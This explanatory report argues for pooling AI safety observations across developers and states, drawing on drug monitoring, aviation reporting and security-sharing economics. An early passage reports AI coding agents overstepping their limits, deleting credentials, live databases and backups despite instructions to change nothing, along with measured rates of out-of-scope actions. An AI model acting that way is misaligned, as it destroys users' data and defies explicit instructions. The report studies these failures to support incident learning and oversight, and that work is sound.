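# Pooling AI safety observations across countries and competing developers: lessons from drug monitoring, aviation and cybersecurity

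## What is a pooled safety observation, and why pool at all?

Pooling safety observations means that many organisations keep one shared record of the problems they notice with a technology they all make or use. Drug regulators, airlines and software companies have done this for decades, often with competitors and with states they distrust. Companies that train advanced AI models (developers) have only begun to do so. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes an information-sharing gap among developers and proposes a dedicated organisation to close it.

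A shared record might help engineers spot a pattern in small accidents like this one. A user asks a coding agent, an AI system that runs commands on a computer by itself, to tidy up a folder. The folder holds two project files, two junk files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the credentials for a live system. The agent deletes the junk files and the credentials. An engineer who saw this once in a test log would probably blame the vague request, restore the file and move on. Engineers at three other companies could do the same in the same month, and none of them would know there was a pattern.

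*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents from different makers on this task, and three destroyed the credentials. Agents have also destroyed paying customers' data. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, according to *Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. Days later, a Google coding tool destroyed another user's files, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse*. In 2026, a Cursor agent erased a company's production database and its backup. The press reported these cases, but outsiders learn what a developer finds in its own tests only if the developer chooses to tell them.

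### The terms

An observation is any recorded event or pattern that bears on safety, whether or not harm followed. An incident is an event in which a system causes harm or crosses a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could readily have become an incident but did not, such as when an agent issues a command to delete credentials and a file permission happens to block it. Usage varies; Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents and use "hazard" for the underlying condition in a system that makes either possible.

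A signal is a pattern in reports that suggests, but does not prove, a new or changed risk and calls for investigation. A model-behaviour signal is one that concerns what an AI model does, such as acting outside its assigned task. The pool is the shared record that several developers or states contribute to and learn from, and the custodian is the body that receives, protects and analyses the reports in it. Analysing the reports matters as much as storing them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response.

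A pool of this kind serves a different purpose from a report that a company files so that a regulator can hold it to account. Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, call the two aims safety learning and accountability, and found that few systems pursue both. The two aims require conflicting designs. Learning depends on frank accounts of small failures, including ones that outsiders would never have discovered, and a company will not volunteer those to an agency that may fine it for them. Accountability requires names, duties and penalties. Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems, which seems right, though it leaves open what happens when the regulator asks to see the pool.

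### The arithmetic of rare events

If a fault has probability p of appearing in a single run of a model, and runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each run, and six developers each make 5,000 runs. Each developer has a 39% chance of seeing the fault, while the chance that it appears at least once in their combined 30,000 runs is 95%.

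One sighting rarely persuades anybody, as the tidy-up example suggests. The number needed is arbitrary, but most engineering teams have some threshold before they ask whether cases have a common cause. If it is three sightings, a single developer has about a 1.4% chance of reaching it, and the chance that at least one of the six reaches it alone is about 8%. If the six pool their sightings, the chance is about 58%.

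Pooling also makes it more informative when a fault has not been seen. A developer that has not seen a fault in 5,000 runs can say, with 95% confidence, only that it occurs in fewer than about 1 in 1,700 runs. If the pool has 30,000 runs without the fault, that limit falls to about 1 in 10,000. To draw either conclusion, the custodian needs to know the total number of runs, or the denominator, which a pool that collects only bad events does not have.

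This assumes that the six models share the fault. The table shows what happens as that assumption weakens, and when the models share the fault but developers report only some of what they see.

| Situation | Expected events | At least one report | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, 5,000 runs | 0.5 | 39% | 1.4% |
| Pool of six, all models share the fault | 3 | 95% | 58% |
| Pool of six, three models share it | 1.5 | 78% | 19% |
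| Pool of six, only one model has it | 0.5 | 39% | 1.4% |
| Pool of six, all share it, one event in five reported | 0.6 | 45% | 2.3% |

If only one model has the fault, pooling doesn't improve the chance of detecting it. Pooling can even mislead, because averaging over everybody's runs makes the fault look one-sixth as common as it is for people using that model. A larger pool will also contain more triplets that occur by chance.

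There is some evidence that models from different developers fail alike, which favours pooling. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even after allowing for a common developer. However, choosing a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test is very different from taking an action such as deleting a file.

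*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives mixed evidence on whether models share faults. On a mathematics test, all 17 models examined failed together on about 5% of questions. On a graduate-level science test, there was no question among 130 that all 52 models got wrong. Pooling requires only that a few members have the same fault, so unanimous failure is a harsher test than the case for pooling has to pass. Still, the difference between the two subjects is a reason to check for shared faults one kind of failure at a time.

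The experiments with coding agents add another complication, because the fault may not be in the model. Qu and colleagues ran the same Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.6, inside different agent products, and the share of runs with out-of-scope actions ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%. Products that let the agent act freely did far worse than the one that stops to ask. Anthropic's Claude Code overstepped in none of the paired scenarios when the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to touch, and in 17.1% when it didn't. A developer whose tests always spell out the boundaries could therefore honestly report zero while a rival reported a serious problem. Developers can find faults this common without pooling, but a report of a rarer fault would be close to useless without the product, the settings and the wording of the request.

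### Why rivals hold back

In the last row of the table, where every model shares the fault, a pool that receives one event in five is barely better at reaching three sightings than a developer working alone. Developers also have good reasons to report little. A company that reports a failure creates a document that may surface in a lawsuit, and it may lose customers and get bad press, while every member of the pool benefits from the report. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) adds that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter rivals from cooperating on safety, even where the fear is unfounded.

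Economists studied this problem long before AI developers faced it, because in the late 1990s the US government began encouraging companies to exchange reports of computer break-ins through industry bodies called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) model two firms, each of which spends an amount x on security and passes a fraction θ of what it learns to the other. A firm's chance P of a breach falls as it spends more and as its partner shares more. If a breach would cost the firm L, the firm chooses x to minimize its expected loss plus its spending, P × L + x.

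In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared information replaces a dollar of the firm's own spending. Suppose two firms would each spend $10 on security without sharing, and each now shares half of what it learns. Both then cut their spending to about $6.70 and end up exactly as secure as before.

More generally, firms spend less whenever a partner's information reduces what their own next dollar would achieve. Whether they end up safer depends on how much protection they lose as they cut back. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, security improves even though spending falls. In another, spending drops from 1.70 to 1.56 and the probability of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%, because even a small cut gives up a lot of protection. The firm is still better off, since it saves more than it loses. But the model includes only the firms' own losses. If a failure also hurts people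 outside the firms, as a serious AI accident would, the second case could leave those people worse off.

An AI developer that receives its rivals' findings may run fewer tests of its own, which would shrink the pool. If all six developers in the earlier example cut their runs by a third, the chance of three sightings would fall from 58% to about 32%, still far above the 1.4% that each developer would have alone.

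So far the amount of sharing has been fixed by agreement. When Gordon and colleagues let each firm choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is that nobody shares anything. If one firm shares more, its partner spends less on security and then has less to share in return. This happens even without rivalry, since the model assumes that neither firm gains or loses when the other suffers a breach. The prediction is consistent with a 2002 survey they cite, in which about 48% of respondents said their company told no one after a security incident and fewer than 10% said it told a sharing centre. They propose charging each member for the other's actual losses and paying back a fixed subsidy. This works in theory, but it requires a custodian that can measure those losses and knows how each firm's spending affects its risk.

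Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose a simpler rule for AI, under which only developers that contribute information receive it. This excludes companies that contribute nothing, but it does much less to stop a member from reporting trivial cases and withholding embarrassing ones, unless somebody can check what the member left out.

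Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful result by including customers' reactions. In their model, two firms choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, then compete on price. Sharing can drive buyers away if news of a breach leaks, but it also raises demand by reassuring buyers that the industry is dealing with the problem. If that reassurance is strong enough, one firm sharing or investing more leads the other to do more of both. The incentive to share is stronger between close competitors, because higher demand eases the pressure to cut prices, and for large firms, which spread the gain over more sales.

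This result depends on the reassurance. Gal-Or and Ghose find that neither firm shares if one firm's sharing lowers demand for the other's product. Sharing also becomes less attractive when it reduces a rival's cost on each unit sold, since the rival can then undercut the firm that helped it. Even in the favourable case, firms left to themselves share less than would be best for society. The disagreement with Gordon and colleagues therefore depends largely on whether buyers in fact reward a company for taking part in a pool. Business customers who ask about safety before signing a contract might. Ordinary users seem less likely to, since most would never hear of it.

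AI developers face a further risk that neither model includes, because reporting a dangerous capability also reveals that somebody has built a system with it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyses a developer that can publish a verified warning while a competitor watches and decides whether to speed up. Developers with a valuable lead have the most to lose, so they stay silent more often. In Ding's worked example, they report 18% of their dangerous findings, compared with 28% for other developers, and the competitor accelerates after 61% of warnings.

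Letting developers report confidentially to those who can defend against the danger cuts that last figure to 8% and raises reporting to above 30% for both kinds of developer. Ding chose the parameters behind these numbers, so they are not empirical estimates. The mechanism is still plausible, but it requires that the competitor not see the confidential report. In a pool whose members are the competitors, the custodian would have to pass on the lesson without revealing who is ahead.

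### Three fields to compare

In drug monitoring, national regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, and pass them to a shared international database. Analysts then look for drugs and symptoms that are reported together more often than expected. AI is only partly comparable, because a medicine keeps the same composition for years everywhere it is sold, while developers replace their models within months and customers build different software around them.

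In aviation, pilots, controllers and mechanics confidentially report errors and close calls. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of staff at the US Federal Aviation Administration. Airlines also pool data from their flights. But an airline mostly reports on how it operates aircraft that another company built, whereas an AI developer would be reporting on its own product to its competitors.

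In cybersecurity, someone who finds a software flaw commonly tells the program's maker privately, and the details become public once a fix is ready. Companies also warn each other of attacks through information-sharing centres like those Gordon and colleagues studied. A software flaw is usually at an identifiable place in the code, where a patch can remove it, but an AI agent's tendency to delete too much can't be located that way. Retraining may make the tendency rarer without eliminating it.

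## How does drug monitoring pool reports across countries?

International drug monitoring grew out of the thalidomide disaster. From the late 1950s, many pregnant women took the sedative thalidomide for nausea, and it caused severe malformations in thousands of children. Doctors in West Germany and Australia separately noticed the pattern before the main manufacturer withdrew the drug in late 1961. Several countries then set up systems for doctors to report suspected side effects, and in 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) began to combine their reports. The program had ten founding countries (Lindquist, 2010, *Working together for improved safety of medicines*).

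In January 1978, WHO handed the daily work to Sweden. Under the agreement (Swedish foreign ministry, *Överenskommelse med Världshälsovårdsorganisationen (WHO) om driften av en WHO-enhet*, 1978), WHO keeps responsibility for policy, the participation of national centres and publishing results. Sweden provides the facilities, and a centre in Uppsala collects and analyses the reports. The centre must treat the data as confidentially as WHO's headquarters did. Either side can leave the agreement at the end of any year with six months' notice.

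The centre, now called the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, became a self-financing foundation that sells a dictionary of drug names. At first the Swedish government appointed its whole board. A revised agreement gave WHO three seats from January 2002, according to WHO's *Other collaboration* (2002). The programme now supports more than 180 member countries and regions, by the centre's count.

### The path of one report

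Suppose a patient in Spain develops a dangerous rash a week after starting a new medicine. The patient or the doctor can report it to the national centre. Manufacturers must also report cases they hear of, within 15 days if the reaction is serious and 90 days if it is not. These reports go into EudraVigilance, the database that the European Medicines Agency runs for the EU's national regulators.

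EU law requires the European Medicines Agency to send the Uppsala centre a report of every suspected reaction that occurs in the EU. The agency has transferred these reports regularly since 2017, according to its *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO*. It sent 658,743 in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). *Vigi4Eudra-score*, a study of report quality, searched VigiBase, the Uppsala centre's database, for the identification numbers of 11,178 EudraVigilance reports and found 76% of them. The others may have arrived under a different number or not at all.

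Countries outside the EU send their reports to Uppsala themselves. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre asks for them at least every quarter, in a common electronic format, according to its *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*. In return, members can search VigiBase, use the centre's software for storing and analysing reports, and get training and early warning of possible problems. The software alone might be reason enough for a small regulator to join.

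A program in Uppsala ranks pairs of a drug and a reaction by how much they deserve a closer look. According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, the ranking depends on the statistics described below and on how recent and complete the reports are, how many countries they come from and whether they include a written account of the case. Assessors then check whether the product information already mentions the reaction and read the individual reports for other explanations, such as a second drug. If the suspicion remains after a more thorough assessment, the centre sends it to the national centres as a signal and may later publish it.

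The Uppsala Monitoring Centre cannot order anyone to act on a signal. National regulators decide whether to warn doctors, change the information for patients, issue a public alert or withdraw the drug, according to the centre's *Communicating signals*.

Most potential signals that regulators review are not confirmed. In 2025, the European Medicines Agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, from EudraVigilance and other sources such as the scientific literature. The agency's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, 33 from the agency and 27 from member states. One concerned elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine. By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 had led to changes in the product information, 12 needed only routine monitoring, 21 were still under assessment and one had led to a formal review.

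The EU also ran a pilot in which manufacturers of selected substances looked for signals in the shared database. From February 2018 to December 2025, they sent regulators 61 notifications. Regulators considered 13 of them valid and confirmed one, and the EU has now ended the pilot. Regulators may already have known about some of the other problems, but the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to leave the analysis of pooled reports to the companies whose products they concern.

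### Finding pairs that occur too often

Nobody can read 40 million reports, so software first looks for drugs and reactions that appear together more often than expected. This is called disproportionality analysis. It doesn't require knowing how many people took the drug, because it compares the drug's reports with the other reports in the database. If the drug and the reaction had nothing to do with each other, the expected number of reports that mention both would be

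E = (reports on the drug × reports of the reaction) / all reports.

Suppose a database holds 1,000,000 reports, of which 2,000 concern the drug and 5,000 mention the reaction. The reaction appears in 0.5% of all reports, so it should appear in about 0.5% of the drug's 2,000 reports, which makes E = 10. Suppose the observed number, O, is 40. The Uppsala centre's measure, the information component (IC), is

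IC = log2((O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)) = log2(40.5 / 10.5) ≈ 1.95.

An IC of 0 means that the pair occurs as often as expected, and each additional point means that the ratio of observed to expected reports doubles. The added halves matter when the counts are tiny. If the analyst expected 0.01 reports and received one, the ratio would be 100 without the halves but is only about 3 with them. Teaching slides from Uppsala University describe this as protection against chance findings.

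Analysts also want to know how far the IC could be off by chance, so they calculate the lower end of a 95% interval and look for pairs where it is above zero. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, uses the approximation

lower limit = IC − 3.3 × (O + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (O + 0.5)^(−3/2).

In the example, the lower limit is about 1.42, so the pair probably occurs at least 2.7 times as often as expected.

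A country with a tenth as many reports might have 100,000 in all, including 200 on the drug, 500 of the reaction and 4 of both. The expected number of reports of both is 1, so the pair is again four times as frequent as expected. But the IC is 1.58 and its lower limit is −0.18, which is compatible with no association. If this country screened 1,000 unrelated pairs, each with an expected count of 1, about 19 would reach four reports by chance. If ten such countries pooled their reports, they would have the same counts as in the first example, where the probability of 40 or more reports by chance is less than one in a trillion.

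A single national system can have too few informative reports on an uncommon combination of drugs. For this reason, *Haemorrhagic event reporting with concomitant gemcitabine and warfarin*, a study of bleeding in patients who took a cancer drug with a blood thinner, used VigiBase.

However, combining countries' reports can also create a false signal. Suppose a drug has no effect on fever and is named in 2,000 reports. Half come from a country with 100,000 reports in total, 5% of which mention fever. The other half come from countries with 900,000 reports between them, 1% of which mention fever. We would then expect about 50 reports of fever with the drug from the first country and 10 from the others, or 60 in all. But a calculation that ignores country gives an expected count of only 28, so 60 reports produce a lower limit of 0.66, enough to count as a signal. Analysts can avoid this by calculating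 the expected count within each country and then adding up the results. An AI pool would need to do the same for each developer, since one developer's staff may log a kind of failure that another's ignore.

The Uppsala centre also found several signals by splitting the pool by age. In *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase*, Star, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) divided the reports on patients under 18 that were in the database in September 2014 into four age groups, from newborns to teenagers. They ranked the drug-reaction pairs in each group, then assessed them by hand. After further evaluation, three of the resulting signals led to new warnings in the product information. The warnings are good evidence that the pool reveals risks that earlier checks missed, though they don't prove that the drugs caused the reactions.

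The process can be slow. Across more than 10,000 published signals and statistical associations, the median time from the first report in VigiBase to the communication of the signal was nine years. Some of that delay is unavoidable, because a first report rarely gives much reason for suspicion. Still, even if an AI pool took a tenth as long, developers would often have replaced the model before the signal was communicated.

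### Scale and overlap

*Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) compares VigiBase with three national databases as they stood on 31 December 2025: FAERS for medicines in the US, VAERS for vaccines in the US, and Japan's JADER.

| Database | Reports | After removing duplicates | Share found in none of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| VigiBase | 42.4 million | 39.5 million | 68.4% |
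| FAERS | 26.3 million | 20.3 million | 44.8% |
| VAERS | 2.7 million | 2.3 million | 41.5% |
| JADER | 0.9 million | 0.9 million | 92.4% |

VigiBase and FAERS share about 11.1 million reports, more than half of everything in FAERS. An analyst who finds the same pattern in both may therefore be looking at the same patients twice. Panajotovikj and Mestres identified the shared reports by matching their content. This method can miss a match when one copy has lost some detail, so the true overlap could be larger.

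They also searched each database for statistical associations, leaving out reports on COVID-19 vaccines. They used a measure other than the IC and required at least five reports. VigiBase has far more reports than FAERS but produced fewer associations (1.2 million, compared with 1.6 million), so a larger pool doesn't automatically yield more signals. The researchers suggest that differences in how countries report may dilute the patterns in VigiBase.

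Of the two million distinct associations, 55% appeared in only one database and 0.1% in all four. The last figure is low partly because a database of vaccine reports will rarely flag a cancer drug. But Europe's safety committee assessed only 60 signals in a year, and the gap between that number and two million shows that a statistical flag is worth little until somebody has read the reports behind it. Researchers can produce such flags so easily that some journals have banned papers based on drug-safety databases, according to the notes of Drug Safety Matters, the Uppsala centre's podcast.

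### What distorts the counts

The next table applies the IC formula to the earlier example under several kinds of distortion.

| Situation | Observed | Expected | IC | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small country | 4 | 1 | 1.58 | −0.18 |
| The same country, with one report counted twice | 5 | 1 | 1.87 | 0.31 |
| Ten such countries pooled | 40 | 10 | 1.95 | 1.42 |
| Pooled, half of all reports missing evenly | 20 | 5 | 1.90 | 1.15 |
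| Pooled, three in four reports of this pair missing | 10 | 9.8 | 0.03 | −1.05 |
| Pooled, after a surge of reports on another product | 40 | 36.4 | 0.14 | −0.39 |

Doctors and patients report only a small fraction of drug side effects. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. The median was still 85% for specific pairs of a drug and a serious reaction.

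Reporting rates in other studies vary widely, partly because the studies look at different reactions. *Adverse Drug Reactions in a Tertiary Care Emergency Medicine Ward* found formal reports for 2 of 146 reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, cites a Canadian study in which 4% of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin disease had been reported to the national programme. It also cites a group of 80 patients with severe allergic reactions, 47.5% of whom had a report.

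Disproportionality analysis works well even when reports are missing, as long as they are missing evenly across drugs and reactions, because the observed and expected counts then fall by the same proportion. The pool must still have enough reports to begin with. Drug monitoring can draw on millions of patients, while a small pool, such as that of the six developers in the previous section, has far fewer reports to lose. Selective underreporting does more damage. If doctors stop reporting one reaction to one drug because they consider it well known, or a company withholds reports that embarrass it, the signal disappears from even a large pool.

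Duplicates have the opposite effect. In the table, counting a single report twice turns the small country's inconclusive pattern into an apparent signal. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes how duplicates arise. A doctor and a patient may both report the same case, a follow-up may lose its link to the first report, or several companies may submit a case they read about in the same journal article.

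To find duplicates, the Uppsala centre's older software gave each pair of reports points for every detail they shared, and more points if the detail was rare worldwide. This works badly when a country gives many similar people a drug that is seldom used elsewhere, because reports about different patients then look like duplicates. In one African country, the old method would have removed about 30% of 19,042 reports. Barrett and colleagues checked 15 of the suspected pairs and found no real duplicates. By Panajotovikj and Mestres's count, Africa contributes only 1.6% of the reports in VigiBase, so errors like this remove data from a region that already has little.

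The new method uses each country's own reporting rates and compares all the dates in a report. It would remove only 1.5% of that country's reports. Across VigiBase, 54% of the drug-report pairs it flags are real duplicates, up from 41% with the old method, and for vaccines the figure is 92%. It still misses many duplicates. On test sets of known duplicates among drug reports, it found 40% to 86%, compared with 24% to 53% for the old method. Duplicates are hard to recognise partly because VigiBase, to protect privacy, no longer holds patients' initials and often has less detail than the national centre.

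Events outside medicine also change what people report. COVID-19 vaccines account for 13.9% of all reports in VigiBase and 57.8% of those in VAERS, largely because of a few years of mass vaccination and intense public attention. The last row of the table illustrates such a surge by adding 100,000 reports about an unrelated product, 15,000 of which mention the reaction. The expected count for the first drug rises from 10 to 36, and its signal disappears even though nothing about the drug has changed. Analysts therefore often exclude COVID-19 vaccine reports, as Panajotovikj and Mestres did.

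Lawsuits probably have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Lawyers submit 2.5% of the reports in FAERS whose source is known. Since 2015, the share of digestive-tract tumours has risen by 3.4 percentage points in lawyers' reports and by 4.9 points in VigiBase. Panajotovikj and Mestres suggest that lawsuits over stomach-acid drugs may explain the rise in VigiBase. Reports to an AI pool could shift in the same way after a well-publicised accident, because users would start to report behaviour they had previously ignored.

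A rise in reports can also be a good sign. In Ghana, reports rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018, according to Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues (2023), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*. The increase probably reflects better reporting rather than a tenfold rise in the danger of medicines. A custodian that ranked countries or AI developers as less safe because they had more reports would penalize those that had improved their reporting.

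Even a perfect set of reports would not show how common a reaction is, because the database does not record how many people took the drug. Without that number, Alorfi, Aldabbagh and colleagues could not estimate how often the anaesthetic propofol causes harm, or compare it with other anaesthetics, in *Global pharmacovigilance overview of adverse drug reactions associated with propofol*. If 40 reports represent 6% of the real cases, there were about 670 cases. That is 0.67% of patients if 100,000 people took the drug and 0.0067% if ten million did. A regulator might withdraw the drug at the first rate and do nothing at the second. Regulators have to get the number of patients from other sources, such as sales figures or health records. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can count how often people use it, so the operators of an AI pool could ask for that number with each report.

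## How does aviation pool reports across airlines and states?

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain ridge. United warned its own pilots but no other airline. In December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people aboard. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists both events in the history of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Anyone who works in US aviation can use the system to report an error or hazard in confidence.

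The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched a reporting programme in May 1975. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, it soon asked NASA to take over because NASA had no power to punish anyone. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Airlines, regulators and the EU have since built other systems alongside it.

### How a report moves through ASRS

Two analysts, usually former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they remove the identifying details and send an alert to whoever can fix the problem. They also group reports about the same event and choose some for full analysis, which may include a phone call to the reporter. They then send back the slip with the reporter's name, describe the event in standard terms, add the report to a public database and destroy the original.

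In 2023, NASA forwarded a report about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standards but could be hard to see in bad weather. It promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway, so that pilots would not think the area was in use. NASA can't order such changes and depends on others to make them.

By the end of 2023, ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. It now receives about 408 reports per working day. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, so a count of database entries is a poor measure of how often something happens. Analysts forward reports of accidents and crimes to other agencies instead of processing them.

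### What airlines collect

Most large airlines also run their own reporting programmes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, describes how they work in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). A pilot sends a report to a committee with members from the airline's management, the pilots' union and the FAA. If the report is prompt and detailed, and any violation was inadvertent, the committee accepts it and nobody may use it to discipline the pilot. The committee then looks for the cause and can ask for corrective action.

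Air traffic controllers have a similar programme, and another arrangement matches a controller's account with the pilot's account of the same event. Controllers' share of the reports received by NASA's ASRS rose from about 1% to about 10% after their own programme began forwarding copies, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*.

Airlines also download data from flight recorders, which can reveal problems that the crew did not notice or chose not to report. An airline knows how many flights it made, so it can calculate how often these problems occur. PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, tracks events per 10,000 flights.

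### How rivals came to share

In 2007, the FAA and the industry began to combine these records in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). It started with a few airlines, manufacturers, and government and union representatives, who first agreed on governance, how to convert the data into a common form and what identifying details to remove (FAA, 2021). According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they could build on about seven years of earlier work on combining flight data. The programme had 42 participants in 2012 and more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines.

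Airlines send their data to the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit company that runs a research centre for the FAA. MITRE removes identifying details, adds radar, weather and airport data, and gives members the combined results. By 2025, the pool contained radar tracks from more than 120 million flights and recorder data from more than 32 million.

Since 2010, an airline has been able to compare its own figures with the pool's average, according to ASIAS's *About*, but it can't see those of a named rival. Suppose 12 of every 10,000 of its approaches to an airport trigger a warning that the aircraft is too close to the ground. If the average is 4, the airline should probably look at its own training or procedures. If the average is also 12, the problem is more likely to be the approach itself, which the airline could not have discovered alone. Small operators have another reason to join. The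 NBAA, a business aviation association, points out that they may make too few flights to see their own risks.

Members may use the pool only to improve safety, not to compete, for example by advertising that they are safer than average. A board drawn from government and industry decides which analyses MITRE may do, and even the NTSB needs its approval. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB can ask only about specific accidents involving US airlines, and it can't publish what it receives until the board has reviewed it. These strict limits probably made it easier for rivals to join, but they also leave outsiders little ability to check whether the pool is missing something.

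Analysts found in the pooled data, for example, that some crews began their takeoff without extending the flaps, the wing panels that provide extra lift at low speed. Others moved the flaps during the takeoff run. An airliner that takes off without flaps may fail to climb, as happened in Madrid in 2008, when 154 people died. In 2014, the FAA warned all operators about both errors in its first safety alert based on ASIAS data. Such alerts recommend action but don't require it.

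### Europe and the international rules

The US programmes described so far are mostly voluntary, but European law makes many reports compulsory. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, controllers, engineers, and airport and ground staff, among others, to report events that endangered an aircraft or anyone in or near it, or would if nobody corrected the problem. They can report other hazards voluntarily.

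Staff have 72 hours to report an event, normally to their employer. The employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority, so the authority may not hear about the event until six days after it happened. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send the authority a preliminary analysis within 30 days of the original report and, in most cases, a final analysis within three months. A pool of AI reports could also allow more time for analysis than for the first report, since a company can rarely explain a failure within the first few days.

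National authorities pass their reports to the European Central Repository, which the European Commission manages. Every aviation regulator and accident investigator in the EU has full online access to it, according to a European Parliament summary. An authority in Portugal can therefore check whether its counterparts in Finland or Greece have seen the same fault.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also runs Data4Safety, the closest European counterpart to ASIAS. This voluntary programme combines flight-recorder data with safety reports, traffic data and weather. The recorder data can reveal events that are missing from the repository because nobody noticed or reported them.

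The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets worldwide standards. In Annex 13, ICAO asks the state where an accident occurs to investigate it in order to prevent another accident rather than to assign blame. It also asks for a final report within twelve months where possible (Wood, 2026, *NTSB Final Report*). In Annex 19, it asks states to set up both mandatory and voluntary systems for reporting incidents. The voluntary systems follow a model that had already spread from the US to Britain in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997.

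ICAO's standards leave states a good deal of freedom, because a state that does not follow one can notify ICAO of the difference. States send ICAO data on accidents and serious incidents involving larger aircraft. But aviation has no worldwide equivalent of VigiBase for everyday reports, so a close call in Brazil and a similar one in Japan may never appear in the same database.

### How much of the safety record is due to reporting?

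The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to MITRE (2021). If it fell by the same percentage every year, it was already about 80% lower when ASIAS began in 2007, so ASIAS cannot explain most of the improvement. MITRE also credits better aircraft and air traffic management, regulation, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a government-industry group that agrees on safety measures. The team adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without a prior accident or incident, only in 2014.

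In *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, McCollum nonetheless attributes the US safety record "in large part" to ASIAS. McCollum was writing for MITRE, which runs the analysis and so has an interest in the claim. US passenger airlines had no major crash between February 2009 and January 2025, but aircraft and training also improved in those years.

Older reporting systems may have contributed to the earlier decline, since ASRS had existed for more than 20 years by 1998. Nobody can say how much, because no similar country had the same aircraft and rules but no reporting. Better evidence supports the narrower claim that reports lead people to find and fix particular hazards, such as the markings in Los Angeles.

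### The collision near Washington

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the east bank of the Potomac River with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The jet was about to land on runway 33, across the river. Even a helicopter that stayed at 200 feet and over the bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to that runway, and the gap was smaller farther out over the river.

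Six weeks later, the NTSB announced that helicopters and commercial aircraft had had 15,214 close encounters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. The final report shows that analysts obtained this number from radar data after the crash, although FlightGlobal quoted the NTSB's chair as saying that the data came from a voluntary reporting system. People had reported very few of the encounters.

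| Record | Encounters per year | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' reports to their employers | 18 | The airline concerned, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 8 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 2 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Reports to ASRS | 0.9 | Public |
| Army near-miss reports | 0 | Army |
| Cockpit warnings of a nearby helicopter | 1,332 | The airline concerned, ASIAS |
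| Radar: within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes | 67 | FAA |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | 4,681 | FAA, ASIAS |

These figures cover different periods, and several reports may describe the same event. Most of the 15,214 encounters were probably not near misses. A nautical mile is about 6,000 feet, and radar doesn't show whether the pilots could see each other and were keeping apart by sight, as the rules allowed. The aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically in only 85 cases, but that is about two a month, and a single collision could kill dozens of people.

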